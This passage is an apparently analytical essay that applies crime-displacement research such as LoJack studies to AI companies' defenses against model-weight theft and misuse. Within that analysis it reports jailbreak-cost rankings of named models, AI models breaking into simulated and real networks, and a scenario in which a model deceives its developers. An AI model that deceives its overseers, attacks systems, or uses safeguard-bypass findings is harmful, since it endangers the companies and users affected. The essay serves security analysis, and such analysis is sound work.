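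Visible guards can reduce crime without pushing it into nearby areas. After a terrorist attack on the main Jewish center in Buenos Aires in 1994, the government gave every Jewish institution in the city 24-hour police protection. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) used this as a natural experiment, since car theft had not influenced where the police were posted. Car theft fell sharply close to the guards, with no appreciable effect farther away.

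Even this result is open to dispute. Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013) reexamined the same experiment in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*. According to Maheshri and Mastrobuoni, the reexamination found some evidence of displacement but not enough data for a firm conclusion.

### Precautions that thieves can and can't see

A precaution can send a thief elsewhere only if he knows about it before he chooses a target. *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (Shavell, 1991) builds a model around this point. A thief can see iron bars on a window before he chooses a house, but he can't see a safe until he is inside.

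In the model, a household spends x on precautions. A thief enters with probability p, and if he does, he takes s(x), which is smaller when x is larger. The household wants to minimize p × s(x) + x, its expected loss plus what it spends. Shavell separates three benefits:

- Theft reduction: a thief who gets in takes less. Bars and safes both do this.
- Diversion: the thief picks another house, so p falls for this household. Only visible precautions do this.
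- Deterrence: if all households protect themselves, stealing pays less everywhere, thieves put less effort into it, and p falls for everyone. Hidden precautions can do this too, because thieves learn from experience what a typical house contains.

A hypothetical example shows how these benefits affect what people buy. Suppose each household has a 10 percent chance of a burglary that would cost it $1,000, so its expected loss is $100. A precaution costs $60 and halves what a thief can take. If the precaution is hidden, the household's expected loss falls to $50. The household won't buy it, because it would spend $60 to save $50.

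A visible precaution also leads most thieves to target a neighbor instead. If the household's chance of a burglary drops to 2 percent, its expected loss falls from $100 to $10, so the precaution is well worth buying.

Once every household has bars, however, burglars have no easier house to move to. The bars can then help only by reducing how much is stolen and deterring burglary altogether. If lower returns persuade enough thieves to stop that the chance of burglary falls to 6 percent, each household's expected loss is $30, so it has spent $60 to save $70. If the chance falls only to 9 percent, the expected loss is $45, and each household has spent $60 to save $55. In that case, they would all be better off if none had bars, but no household wants to be the only one without them.

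Shavell proves that people acting alone take fewer hidden precautions than they would choose as a group, because they ignore the deterrence that benefits everyone. They may take too many or too few visible precautions, depending on whether these divert offenders to other targets more than they deter crime.

### The hidden car tracker in the United States

Economists have studied one hidden precaution, LoJack, which is a small radio transmitter for tracking stolen cars. An installer hides it in one of many possible places inside the car, and nothing on the outside shows that it is there. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, explains that the company sold LoJack as a way to recover stolen cars, not to deter theft, and that labeling a car as having the device might have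 made recovery less likely.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied how LoJack affected car theft where it was available. LoJack launched in Massachusetts in 1986 and served 12 markets by the end of 1994. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had it, so buying it didn't make the buyer's car a less likely target than any other. Any fall in the overall theft rate therefore benefited every car owner, whether or not they had bought LoJack.

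After LoJack arrived, car theft fell sharply in central cities and more modestly in the rest of each state, while rates of other crimes hardly changed. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of the research, reports that theft rates dropped by 50 percent in Boston, 35 percent in Newark and almost 20 percent in Los Angeles and Long Beach. These figures only compare theft before and after LoJack, so other causes may account for part of the declines. Ayres and Levitt estimate that in central cities, every three LoJacks prevented one theft a year.

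LoJack could have this effect because it made stealing any car more dangerous. Police recovered 95 percent of stolen cars that had it, compared with roughly 60 percent of all stolen cars, and the arrest rate was three times as high. In Los Angeles alone, it led police to 53 "chop shops," where criminals take stolen cars apart and sell the pieces. Closing a chop shop also hurts thieves who have never stolen a car with LoJack.

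LoJack buyers got less than 10 percent of its total benefit. As a result, far fewer people bought it than would have been best for car owners as a whole. Shavell's model predicts this underinvestment when a precaution is hidden.

### The same device in Mexico, where thieves knew which cars had it

In Mexico, Ford had an exclusive agreement to install LoJack for free in certain new models in four states, and its dealers advertised this heavily. The transmitter was still hidden inside the car, but a thief could tell from a new car's model and where it was sold whether it was likely to have one.

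Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, studied a program that put LoJack, a tracking device, in some Ford models in four states. He used insurers' reports to compare thefts before and after the program began, both for those models and for other cars, in the four states and in the rest of the country. The theft risk for cars with LoJack fell by 48 percent, or about 119 thefts a year. In states without the program, thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year, so about 18 percent of the thefts prevented in the four states had moved elsewhere.

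The increase was concentrated in the nearest states, where the theft risk for those models rose by 156 percent. He found no significant change farther away. He also found no clear shift towards other models, even in the states with LoJack, where unprotected cars were parked on the same streets. His explanation is that many thieves were supplying a market for spare parts, and parts for one model can't be used to repair another. These thieves would therefore rather steal the same model across a state border than a different model nearby.

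The 18 percent figure is uncertain because the estimate is sensitive to the choice of sample and statistical method. Gonzalez-Navarro's 2008 working paper estimated that most of the prevented thefts moved to neighboring states. The later paper used a different sample and method and estimated a much smaller share. Both papers found that some theft moved, mainly to the same models nearby.

The direction of the results matches Shavell's model. The precaution protected everyone when thieves couldn't tell who had it, but when they could, it protected its owners partly at other people's expense. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because the United States and Mexico differ in many ways besides what thieves knew.

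Evidence from Mexico suggests that a hidden defense can work even if few people have it. The recovery service was free for a year, and only 60 percent of owners paid to renew it, so thieves could no longer tell which of the older cars still had it. Gonzalez-Navarro found that theft risk was 51 percent lower in the first year and 44 percent lower in the second. In the American study, only about 2 percent of cars had the device.

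### What this means for AI companies

Research on crime has found that many offenders who meet an obstacle commit fewer crimes. If the same is true of opportunistic amateurs who attack AI companies, better protection at one company won't send all of them to its competitors, and may even discourage some of them from trying the others.

These findings are a poor guide to how a foreign intelligence service would behave. Most of the people studied were burglars, car thieves and other ordinary offenders with many possible targets. They gave up because they lacked the motivation, skills or local knowledge to go elsewhere. An intelligence service can pay people to acquire the skills and can reach companies in other countries over the internet.

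In the crime studies, offenders who didn't move to other targets usually stopped, and crime in the treated area fell. A state that wants one company's model may instead keep attacking that company because no other model will do. Low displacement would then not mean that the company faces fewer attacks.

Researchers can't settle this by repeating the crime studies on AI companies, because there are too few companies to form a control group, thefts of model weights are rare, and a company might not notice one. An estimate like the 18 percent from Mexico requires thousands of targets and a reliable count of thefts.

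The kinds of displacement that researchers have studied least may matter most for AI companies. A state that can't get in over the network may try to recruit an employee, much as traffickers in Rotterdam turned to people who worked at the port. If a company has only improved its defenses against outsiders, the attacker may switch methods and still target that company.

In the Mexican case, thieves went after the same car model where it had less protection. For stolen weights, the nearest equivalent is another copy of the same AI model, perhaps in a different data center or with a business partner. One of a company's less protected copies may be a perfect substitute for its best-protected one, and comparing the company with its competitors would not reveal this weakness.

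### Which defenses attackers can see

AI companies have both visible and hidden defenses, and which ones are visible differs between misuse and theft. Many safeguards against misuse are visible to anyone who tries the service. Customers quickly find out whether a company checks their identity and whether its model refuses their requests. These safeguards can therefore divert people to another company's model, if it would serve them nearly as well. Background monitoring is harder to see, at least until the company closes an account.

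An AI company's defenses against theft are mostly hidden. Outsiders can read what the company publishes about its security, but they can't easily check whether it is true or complete. A public claim is therefore a weaker signal than a guard at a bank's door, and it probably diverts fewer attackers. If attackers do believe the claim, the effect on other companies should be similar to what happened with the Italian banks, with more of the attacks going to companies whose protection is visibly weaker.

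Hidden detection could work more like LoJack. If criminals know that some AI companies are very good at spotting and tracing intruders, but not which ones, then every attack on an AI company carries a higher risk, including attacks on companies with poor detection. This works only if attackers know that such defenses exist and fear getting caught. A company can help make the defenses known by announcing that it has strong detection while keeping the details secret.

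The comparison with LoJack fails in two ways. Police could recover a stolen car, but no tracker can recover every copy of a stolen model. LoJack also deterred thieves because it led to arrests, while hackers working for a state risk little more than exposing a flaw they would like to use again.

AI companies have a better reason to pay for hidden defenses than car owners had to buy LoJack. LoJack didn't make the car it was installed in harder to steal, so nearly all of its benefit went to other people. But a hidden defense that makes a theft of model weights fail protects the company that paid for it. Companies have less reason to pay for work that begins after a theft, such as tracing the intruders and warning competitors, because they have already lost the model and most of the benefit goes to others.

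## Judging protection against theft of model weights

A thief who finds one AI company too hard to rob may go to another, depending largely on why he wants the weights. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study of weight security, said in an interview that less capable attackers usually want money, though surprisingly many break into things for fun (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that Banerjee calls hastily written, adds motives for more serious thieves, including resale, faster research and ideology.

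The table shows how these motives apply to four kinds of thief. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

| Thief | What the weights are worth to him | Would another model do? | Does beating competitors protect the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionist | What the developer would pay to keep them private | A competitor's private model would, but an open-weight model wouldn't | Often, if he has time for only one victim |
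| Commercial rival | Little if it sells the model openly, more if it uses the model in secret | An open-weight model would do for most businesses, but not for a leading AI company | Not if the company is the leader |
| Insider | A bribe, or the satisfaction of publishing them | He can reach only his employer's models | No |
| State | A lead in research, or military and surveillance uses | Only one that is nearly as capable | Rarely, and least of all for the leader |

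### Extortionists and other criminals

An extortionist threatens to publish what he has stolen unless the owner pays. He has no use for an open-weight model, because its weights are already public, but he has many other possible victims, such as a competitor with private weights or a hospital with patient records. Relative security therefore works better against him than against the other thieves in the table.

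Stolen weights may also be poorly suited to ransom, because a company that pays can't be sure the thief hasn't kept a copy. A developer that expects to be cheated may refuse to pay, in which case a criminal would do better to target a victim who urgently needs something back.

A criminal could try to sell the weights instead. Banerjee suggests that a government might pay more than $100 million for them, but he doubts they are worth that much, and he thinks only countries racing to build the most advanced AI would buy them. Selling access to the stolen model looks even less promising, because in his view even a state like Russia has too few chips to compete with OpenAI on price.

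Open-weight models also limit what a buyer would pay for stolen weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed models by six months to a year. A buyer is paying for that lead, which shrinks while the thief looks for a customer. If a stolen model is nine months ahead and the sale takes four months, the buyer gets a five-month lead.

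A criminal who plans to sell a stolen model to a government has to steal one the government wants. He may have no interest in AI himself, but he will prefer the best model, so a company would be wrong to expect him to take just any model.

Banerjee also mentions activists who might steal and publish a model because they believe all models should be open. He considers this very unlikely. Such activists would have no reason to steal an open-weight model and would probably be most drawn to the best-known closed one.

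### Commercial rivals

Most businesses that want a capable model can legally download an open-weight one for free. The companies with a reason to steal weights are other AI developers, and even they would have trouble using stolen weights. Banerjee points out that a developer can train a secret response into its model and later use it to check whether someone else is selling a stolen copy.

He also thinks a rival would learn little from the weights alone about how to build the next model, because they reveal the architecture but not much about the training. An exception is a model that has learned from the company's internal documents, because a thief could ask it about them. But a rival would usually get more from the research secrets themselves.

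Comparing a company's security with its competitors' makes little sense when the thief is one of those competitors. The second-best AI company gains nothing by stealing the third-best company's model. If it steals a model, it will steal the leader's, however weak the other companies' protection is.

### Insiders

An employee might steal the weights out of conviction, or because somebody bribed or blackmailed him, regardless of how secure other companies are. Nevo argues that no head of a leading AI company has 50 employees he can be at least 98 percent confident wouldn't steal the weights.

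Suppose a company did have 50 such people and gave them all full access. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98 to the fiftieth power, or about 36 percent. Limiting access to ten people raises that chance to 82 percent. To keep the risk of a leak below 5 percent with all 50, the company would need to be about 99.9 percent sure of each person.

The 98 percent is Nevo's illustration, not a measured rate, and most employees will never receive a serious bribe. But the calculation shows why the number of people with access matters so much, and a company can reduce that number without knowing anything about its competitors.

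A foreign intelligence service that recruits employees can choose which company to target. If one company watches its staff closely and another doesn't, the service may recruit at the second, provided it wants what the second company has.

### States

States have the most uses for stolen weights. Banerjee lists mass surveillance and weapons development, for which a state would first remove the model's safeguards. He thinks a model that its developer uses internally but hasn't released would be particularly valuable if it speeds up AI research.

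His example is a future model that makes such research five times as fast. A country that ran it for six months could do thirty months of research at its old pace, a gain of two years. This is close to an upper limit, since to gain that much the country would need enough chips to run the model on the same scale as its developer does. Banerjee thinks a model that doesn't speed up research may be much less valuable to steal.

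An open-weight model can't give a state a lead over other countries, because they can all download it. But it may be good enough for a specific harmful purpose. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* reports that when OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. A state that wanted only this kind of help would have gained very little by stealing the closed model.

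How long stolen weights stay valuable also depends on how they are used. Nevo accepts that newer models reduce the value of stolen weights in economic competition between countries, although he thinks a theft could still put a country years ahead of where it would have been. He worries most about someone using the model "to do something terrible." A better model from the developer a few months later wouldn't help the victims.

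For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what AI security needs most. They put a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage by states at the top of the list. The paper also concludes that AI companies face threats from states that no single company can handle. Some of its authors disclose that they own or work for security companies that could profit from its recommendations, but those companies do not sell a government deterrence strategy.

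### Four conditions that defeat the relative standard

Being harder to attack than competitors is least useful to the company with the best model, because a state will choose another target only if the added difficulty outweighs the model's extra value.

The best model may be one the public hasn't seen. Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* describes two lapses that revealed the existence of such models. Journalists learned of Anthropic's Mythos from a publicly accessible database, and unreleased OpenAI models briefly appeared in a menu in Codex, the company's coding tool. The OpenAI lapse exposed no weights, but a thief could learn from either lapse that there were unreleased models to steal.

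The relative standard also fails when the attacker can pursue several companies. In an operation that began in 2019, a group that investigators link to Russian intelligence compromised the software supplier SolarWinds and through it gained access to 18,000 organizations. According to Nevo, the group chose more than 200 of them for closer attention, including Microsoft, Cisco and several US government departments, and directed each of those attacks by hand. Distillation seems to follow a similar pattern. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the six China-based firms that US agencies accuse of it targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, which are made by four different American companies.

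A security lead protects a company less against an attacker who has time to keep trying, even if he never attacks anyone else. Suppose he has a 2 percent chance each month of stealing company A's weights and a 4 percent chance of stealing company B's. After a year, the chance that he has succeeded is 22 percent at A and 39 percent at B. After three years it is 52 percent at A and 77 percent at B, so A has probably lost its weights even though it is still safer than B.

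One model's weights may not need protection for three years. If open-weight models catch up within a year, the weights need protection for only about that long. But by then the company will have a newer model to protect, and an attacker who already has a foothold in its network can wait for it.

Finally, a theft can't be undone, even if the company stops every later attempt. The thief can also pass on copies, so a company that considers only who might break in may overlook others who could end up with the model.

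These conditions cause different problems. Having the best model makes a company the attacker's first choice, while an attacker with enough people or time can attack several companies. The permanence of a theft doesn't affect whom he attacks, but it makes misjudging him much more harmful. A company with an ordinary model and only hurried criminals to worry about can still benefit a lot from being harder to steal from than its competitors.

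### What the public record shows

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No confirmed case appears to have become public in the year since.

RAND's count of one or arguably two irreversible cases refers to leaks. In 2023, somebody published the weights of Meta's Llama, which Meta was already giving to almost anyone who asked and planned to release anyway. In 2024, Miqu, a model from the French company Mistral, appeared online. Mistral's chief executive blamed an "overenthusiastic employee" of a customer. Nevo says neither company had treated its model as a critical secret, and he doesn't regard these cases as the kind of theft he worries about.

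Other security failures have come close to the companies' important assets. Bengio and colleagues mention an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. Value The Markets reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 files of source code for about three hours.

The best-known criminal case involves research secrets. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department, he copied more than a thousand confidential files, mostly about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers, while secretly working with two technology companies in China. He started copying the files in May 2022, and Google didn't find out until around the beginning of 2024.

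Google took more than a year and a half to notice a theft, and the SolarWinds attackers were inside their victims' networks for about 14 months before anyone caught them. A thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer may have no reason to suspect a theft. Even if the developer finds out, the public may not. Nevo says that companies often play down what they have lost and governments often keep the details secret. Banerjee expects exposure to harm the thief diplomatically if it is a state, so a state that stole a model would usually want to keep quiet too.

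Suppose each theft has a 20 percent chance of becoming public. The chance of hearing nothing would then be 80 percent after one theft, 51 percent after three, and 11 percent after ten. The lack of known thefts is therefore fairly good evidence against many thefts but weak evidence against one or two, which could be enough to do the damage.

There is more evidence about weak attackers than strong ones. Nevo says security teams see tens of thousands of amateur and opportunistic attacks every year, and that capable companies can usually detect and stop them. He describes "huge uncertainty" about the most capable states, and experts disagree about whether any company could keep them out.

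Even a complete record of thefts wouldn't show whether the relative standard works. A company whose weights have never been stolen may have turned attackers away, sent them to a competitor, or never interested them.

### The theft in AI 2027

Because the record is so thin, people also use invented scenarios to think about what a state might do. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read example, tells a month-by-month story of how advanced AI might develop. Its main companies are fictional. OpenBrain is the leading American developer, and its American competitors are three to nine months behind. DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, is about six months behind OpenBrain.

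In the story, China's leaders decide to steal OpenBrain's weights. OpenBrain has reached SL3, RAND's level for stopping criminal syndicates and insiders, which is close to where the recent security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic. The planners think they can succeed, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. They can steal the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one and risk OpenBrain becoming too hard to steal from. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2.

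A weaker American company would never have been a good substitute target. DeepCent is already about level with some of OpenBrain's competitors, so China might have gained little by stealing from one of them. OpenBrain could have been the target even if it had been far more secure than any of its competitors.

In response to the theft, the US government sends military and intelligence staff to help guard OpenBrain and launches cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little immediate damage. Both countries move forces near Taiwan. Later in the year, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model is deceiving them, and people who oppose slowing down argue that DeepCent is only two months behind.

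Critics have mostly attacked the scenario's speed and its view of defense. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), written under the name titotal, argues that the forecasts behind the dates rest on weak theory and little evidence. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objects that the story lets the leading AI become enormously powerful while everyone else's defenses barely improve. He expects computer security to favor defenders in the long run. If he is right, a theft like this one would be hardest when the models are most valuable.

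These criticisms concern when a theft might happen and whether it would work, not which company China would target. The assumption that China gets only one chance may also be wrong. Banerjee raises the possibility that attackers would get only one, because a robbed company would tighten its security, but he adds that he wouldn't be surprised if they had many. If they did, China could steal both Agent-1 and Agent-2 instead of having to choose between them.

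### When the thief turns to research secrets

In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies constantly steal OpenBrain's research secrets, even while the weights are still too hard to reach. A real company that protects its weights very well could likewise divert attackers to its other assets.

Suppose a state values a company's weights at 1,000 and its research secrets at 500, and an attempt to steal either costs 20. The state has a 20 percent chance of getting the weights and a 30 percent chance of getting the secrets, so its expected gain is 180 from trying to steal the weights and 130 from trying to steal the secrets. The company then cuts the chance of losing the weights to 2 percent. The state now expects to gain nothing from trying to steal them, but it can still expect 130 from the secrets. Cutting the chance of weight theft by a factor of ten has therefore reduced the state's best expected gain by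 less than a third.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' RAND study covers these secrets, which they call algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They don't measure how often attackers switch from weights to insights, but they explain why the switch could be attractive. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. That is roughly a threefold gain each year, so for a country short of chips, stealing a year's worth of methods could be a bit like tripling its supply.

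A thief can use a stolen model immediately, but a good training method can improve every model he builds afterwards, provided he has enough chips, data and skilled engineers to use it. A criminal gang has none of these and could only sell the method, but a state with its own AI industry may have all of them. The study suggests that some insights could be worth more to such a state than any single model.

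Insights are also harder to guard. A company can keep its weights on a few well-protected servers, but its methods are in code, documents, messages and the heads of its staff. Some of the most important ideas in AI are short enough to explain in a conversation. The study lists 44 ways insights could get out. Its 20 experts rated many of the human ones, such as careless talk and weak procedures, as highly feasible even for amateurs. These ratings are judgments, not counts of incidents, though the Ding case fits them.

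The study's five security levels for insights, ISL1 to ISL5, rely mainly on compartmentalization, which limits the information available to each person, team and computer system. ISL1 and ISL2 require little beyond good ordinary practice. ISL3 adds formal rules for classifying information and a program to detect insider threats. At ISL4 and ISL5, a company may have to put researchers in isolated facilities, vet them to government standards and restrict their travel, and it may need the government's help.

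Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it judges that attackers are more interested in the weights. That judgment may be correct when the company makes it and wrong a year later, because better protection of the weights gives attackers a reason to go after the insights instead. A comparison of companies' weight security would not show this change, and the company ranked highest could be the one whose researchers are most worth recruiting for attackers.

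Theft of weights and theft of secrets also overlap. Banerjee notes that anyone able to steal a company's weights has probably stolen many of its secrets too, and the RAND study treats strong protection of the weights as a starting point for protecting insights.

### How AI changes the cost of an attack

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) suggests that AI is quickly making attacks cheaper. The institute, part of the UK government, had AI models attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing. An earlier test network was small and weakly defended, and the institute had planted a way in. Zero Energy had stronger protection and no planted way in.

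Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts without human help, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The cheapest reported run cost about $50.

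The test conditions favored the attacker. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a customer could do with the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A leading AI company should have people watching its network, and its weights may be much better protected than anything in the simulation.

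*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets but didn't succeed against fully hardened ones. The model also passed only 52 percent of the tests of avoiding detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. That lack of progress could matter a lot to an attacker who has to get past a security team.

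Even with these limits, the price is low. RAND gives an amateur attacker a budget of up to $1,000, which would pay for five median runs by GPT-6.2 Astra. Suppose a company's weights are worth $1 million to a criminal after allowing for the trouble of selling them. If an attempt costs $10,000, the company can deter him by keeping his chance of success below 1 percent. If it costs $168, the price of a median run, the company has to keep his chance below about 1 in 6,000. The real cost would be higher, since $168 covers only the use of the model, but the criminal could still afford to attack every AI company instead of only the weakest.

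Most criminals can't currently get a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, but they could if somebody published one. If open-weight models keep trailing the best closed ones by six months to a year, anyone may be able to download a similar model during 2027. Someone who stole the weights of such a model would have it sooner and could use it to attack other companies, which makes the weights more valuable to a state that plans more thefts.

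AI has also carried out attacks outside simulations. In July 2026, as KQED reported, OpenAI said that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, were responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

The AI Security Institute points out that defenders can use the same abilities. A company can use a model to find and fix weaknesses in its network before an attacker finds them. The developer of the strongest model, which is the most attractive target, can do this before anyone else has access to the model. This gives it a few months' advantage if it uses the time to make repairs.

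## Judging safeguards against misuse of a deployed model

Someone who is refused dangerous help by one company's model can ask another company's model within minutes, while a thief who gives up on one AI company has to plan a new break-in elsewhere, which may take months. Misuse is therefore much easier to displace than theft, so the availability of substitutes matters more.

Most people who misuse models don't need the best one. A criminal who wants help with a piece of malicious code can use any model that can write it. A company can therefore prevent a lot of misuse of its own model just by having stricter safeguards than its competitors. Whether this prevents any harm depends on what the refused users do next.

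### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm expected with a model available minus the harm expected without it. The idea became prominent in 2024, when researchers and officials were debating whether developers should publish the weights of capable models. Critics warned that an open-weight model might help people do dangerous things. Defenders replied that this help should be compared with what people could already get from search engines, textbooks and other models.

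Suppose some kind of misuse would cause 100 units of harm a year without a company's model, and 105 if the company offered the model with no safeguards. The marginal risk is the difference, 5. Perfect safeguards would bring the harm back to 100, so safeguards can prevent at most 5 units. Suppose instead that no other model has the dangerous capability, so the harm would be 10 without this model and still 105 with it. The marginal risk is then 95, and safeguards could prevent up to 95 units.

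If a model has an easy substitute, it therefore adds little danger, and its safeguards prevent little harm. A company will tend to stress the first point when it wants to release a model and avoid the second when it wants credit for its safeguards. But it can't consistently claim both that its model is harmless because similar ones exist and that its safeguards are saving many lives.

The answer also depends on which substitutes count. When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it compared the model with both open and closed ones. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI researchers first trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and cyber tasks, as a malicious user might. The further-trained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level for biological risk.

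Comparing gpt-oss with o3 helps show how dangerous gpt-oss could become, but it isn't a good measure of marginal risk. People could use o3 only through OpenAI's service, with OpenAI's safeguards. Marginal risk depends on what a misuser could get without those safeguards, so other open-weight models are a better comparison.

### How much time a safeguard buys

Substitutes for a new model usually appear some months after its release. If open-weight models match a capability after six months, a safeguard on that capability delays misuse by about six months.

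Suppose misuse of a new capability would cause 10 units of harm a month, and the developer's safeguards stop 90 percent of it. Over six months they prevent 54 units. If an open-weight model with the same capability appears after two months, they prevent only 18. Improving the safeguards from 90 to 99 percent would prevent another 5.4 units over the full six months, less than the 9 units the original safeguards would prevent if the open-weight model appeared one month later.

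The safeguards still have some value after the substitute becomes available, because some people can't run a large open-weight model and won't bother to find a service that hosts it. But the people who go to that much trouble are probably more dangerous than the ones who don't.

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models currently trail closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares an open-weight model's release date with the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a general index. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for Epoch AI, cover only cyber capabilities.

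| Capability | Source and date | Gap between open-weight and closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General | Raschka, December 2026 | 64 days when the best open-weight model came out, 93 days a month later |
| General | Mozilla, September 2026 | About 4 months |
| Cyber | AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Cyber | Barry, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Most of these figures are lower than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of six months to a year. They are still rough, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the cyber scores come from only a few tests.

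Raschka's two figures concern Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its weights came out 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. The gap then grew daily because no better open-weight model had appeared. The 64-day figure is more relevant to judging a safeguard because it is how long Fable 5.1's level of general ability was available only from closed models. The lag varies a lot between releases. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model.

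To estimate how much time a safeguard gains, a company should use the gap for the capability it is worried about. For cyberattacks, that time seems to be about twice the general figures, and the gap for biology may differ from both.

The gap also gives everyone else some warning. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that the size of the gap indicates when a capability will be available without the protections a closed developer can apply. If a closed model can do something dangerous in December, hospitals and software companies should probably expect anyone to be able to do it by the following summer.

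### What refused users do next

FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, expects most refused attackers to try several models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it describes them continuing until they give up and settle for something less severe, attract the attention of security staff, or find a model that helps them, whichever happens first. This expectation seems plausible, but FAR.AI did not measure it. Many burglars give up after a setback, but attackers may be more persistent because trying another model takes less effort than travelling to another house.

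Suppose a company's safeguards turn away 100 people who would have used its model to do harm. If 80 of them try another service and half of those succeed, 40 people get the help they wanted and the safeguards have stopped 60. If the other service has no effective safeguards, all 80 succeed and the first company has stopped only the 20 who gave up. The same safeguards can therefore stop three times as many people when the other service is moderately well protected.

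A company can't easily find out which of these cases it is in. It can see what a banned user did on its own service, but not where they went afterwards. It would need to exchange information with its competitors to track them. Companies did this when they investigated attempts to copy their models, and found the same actors on more than one service.

### Which models have the strongest safeguards

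FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, ranks models by the cost to an attacker of reliably getting past their safeguards. FAR.AI ran the same tests on four models under the same conditions, using several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, cyber and other threats. It counted a model as broken in a given area if a single reusable attack worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests, and then estimated the cost of finding such an attack.

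Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best. The researchers found no such attack on either, and estimated that finding one with their tools would cost more than $14,000. An attack on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. Grok 4.5 was the weakest. An attack that worked on it in every area cost $58, and one for cyber alone cost $24. Defeating the best safeguards in the test would therefore cost at least 240 times as much as defeating the weakest.

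This ranking is a good guide to which model a misuser with little money would end up using. Someone willing to spend $500 would fail with Claude and succeed with Grok, as long as Grok could do what he wanted. The ranking is a worse guide to how much harm the strong safeguards prevented, because that depends on how many people switched to a model with weaker ones.

FAR.AI also published a minimum standard, which requires developers to withstand attacks that other developers already stop. FAR.AI says that meeting this standard doesn't make a model secure.

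Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a larger comparison covering 54 models, found large differences between companies, as FAR.AI did. It reports how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the rate for chemical weapons requests was 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons requests, the rates were 2.9 and 6.2 percent. The models and the measure differ from FAR.AI's, so the two sets of results can't confirm each other directly.

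Whoever runs an open-weight model can choose whether to use extra filters, so it isn't obvious how to include these models fairly in such a ranking. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models itself without extra filters (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). This is the right choice for studying misuse, since a motivated misuser would also run them without filters. The firm's index also gives credit for answering harmless requests. Otherwise, a model that refused everything would come first.

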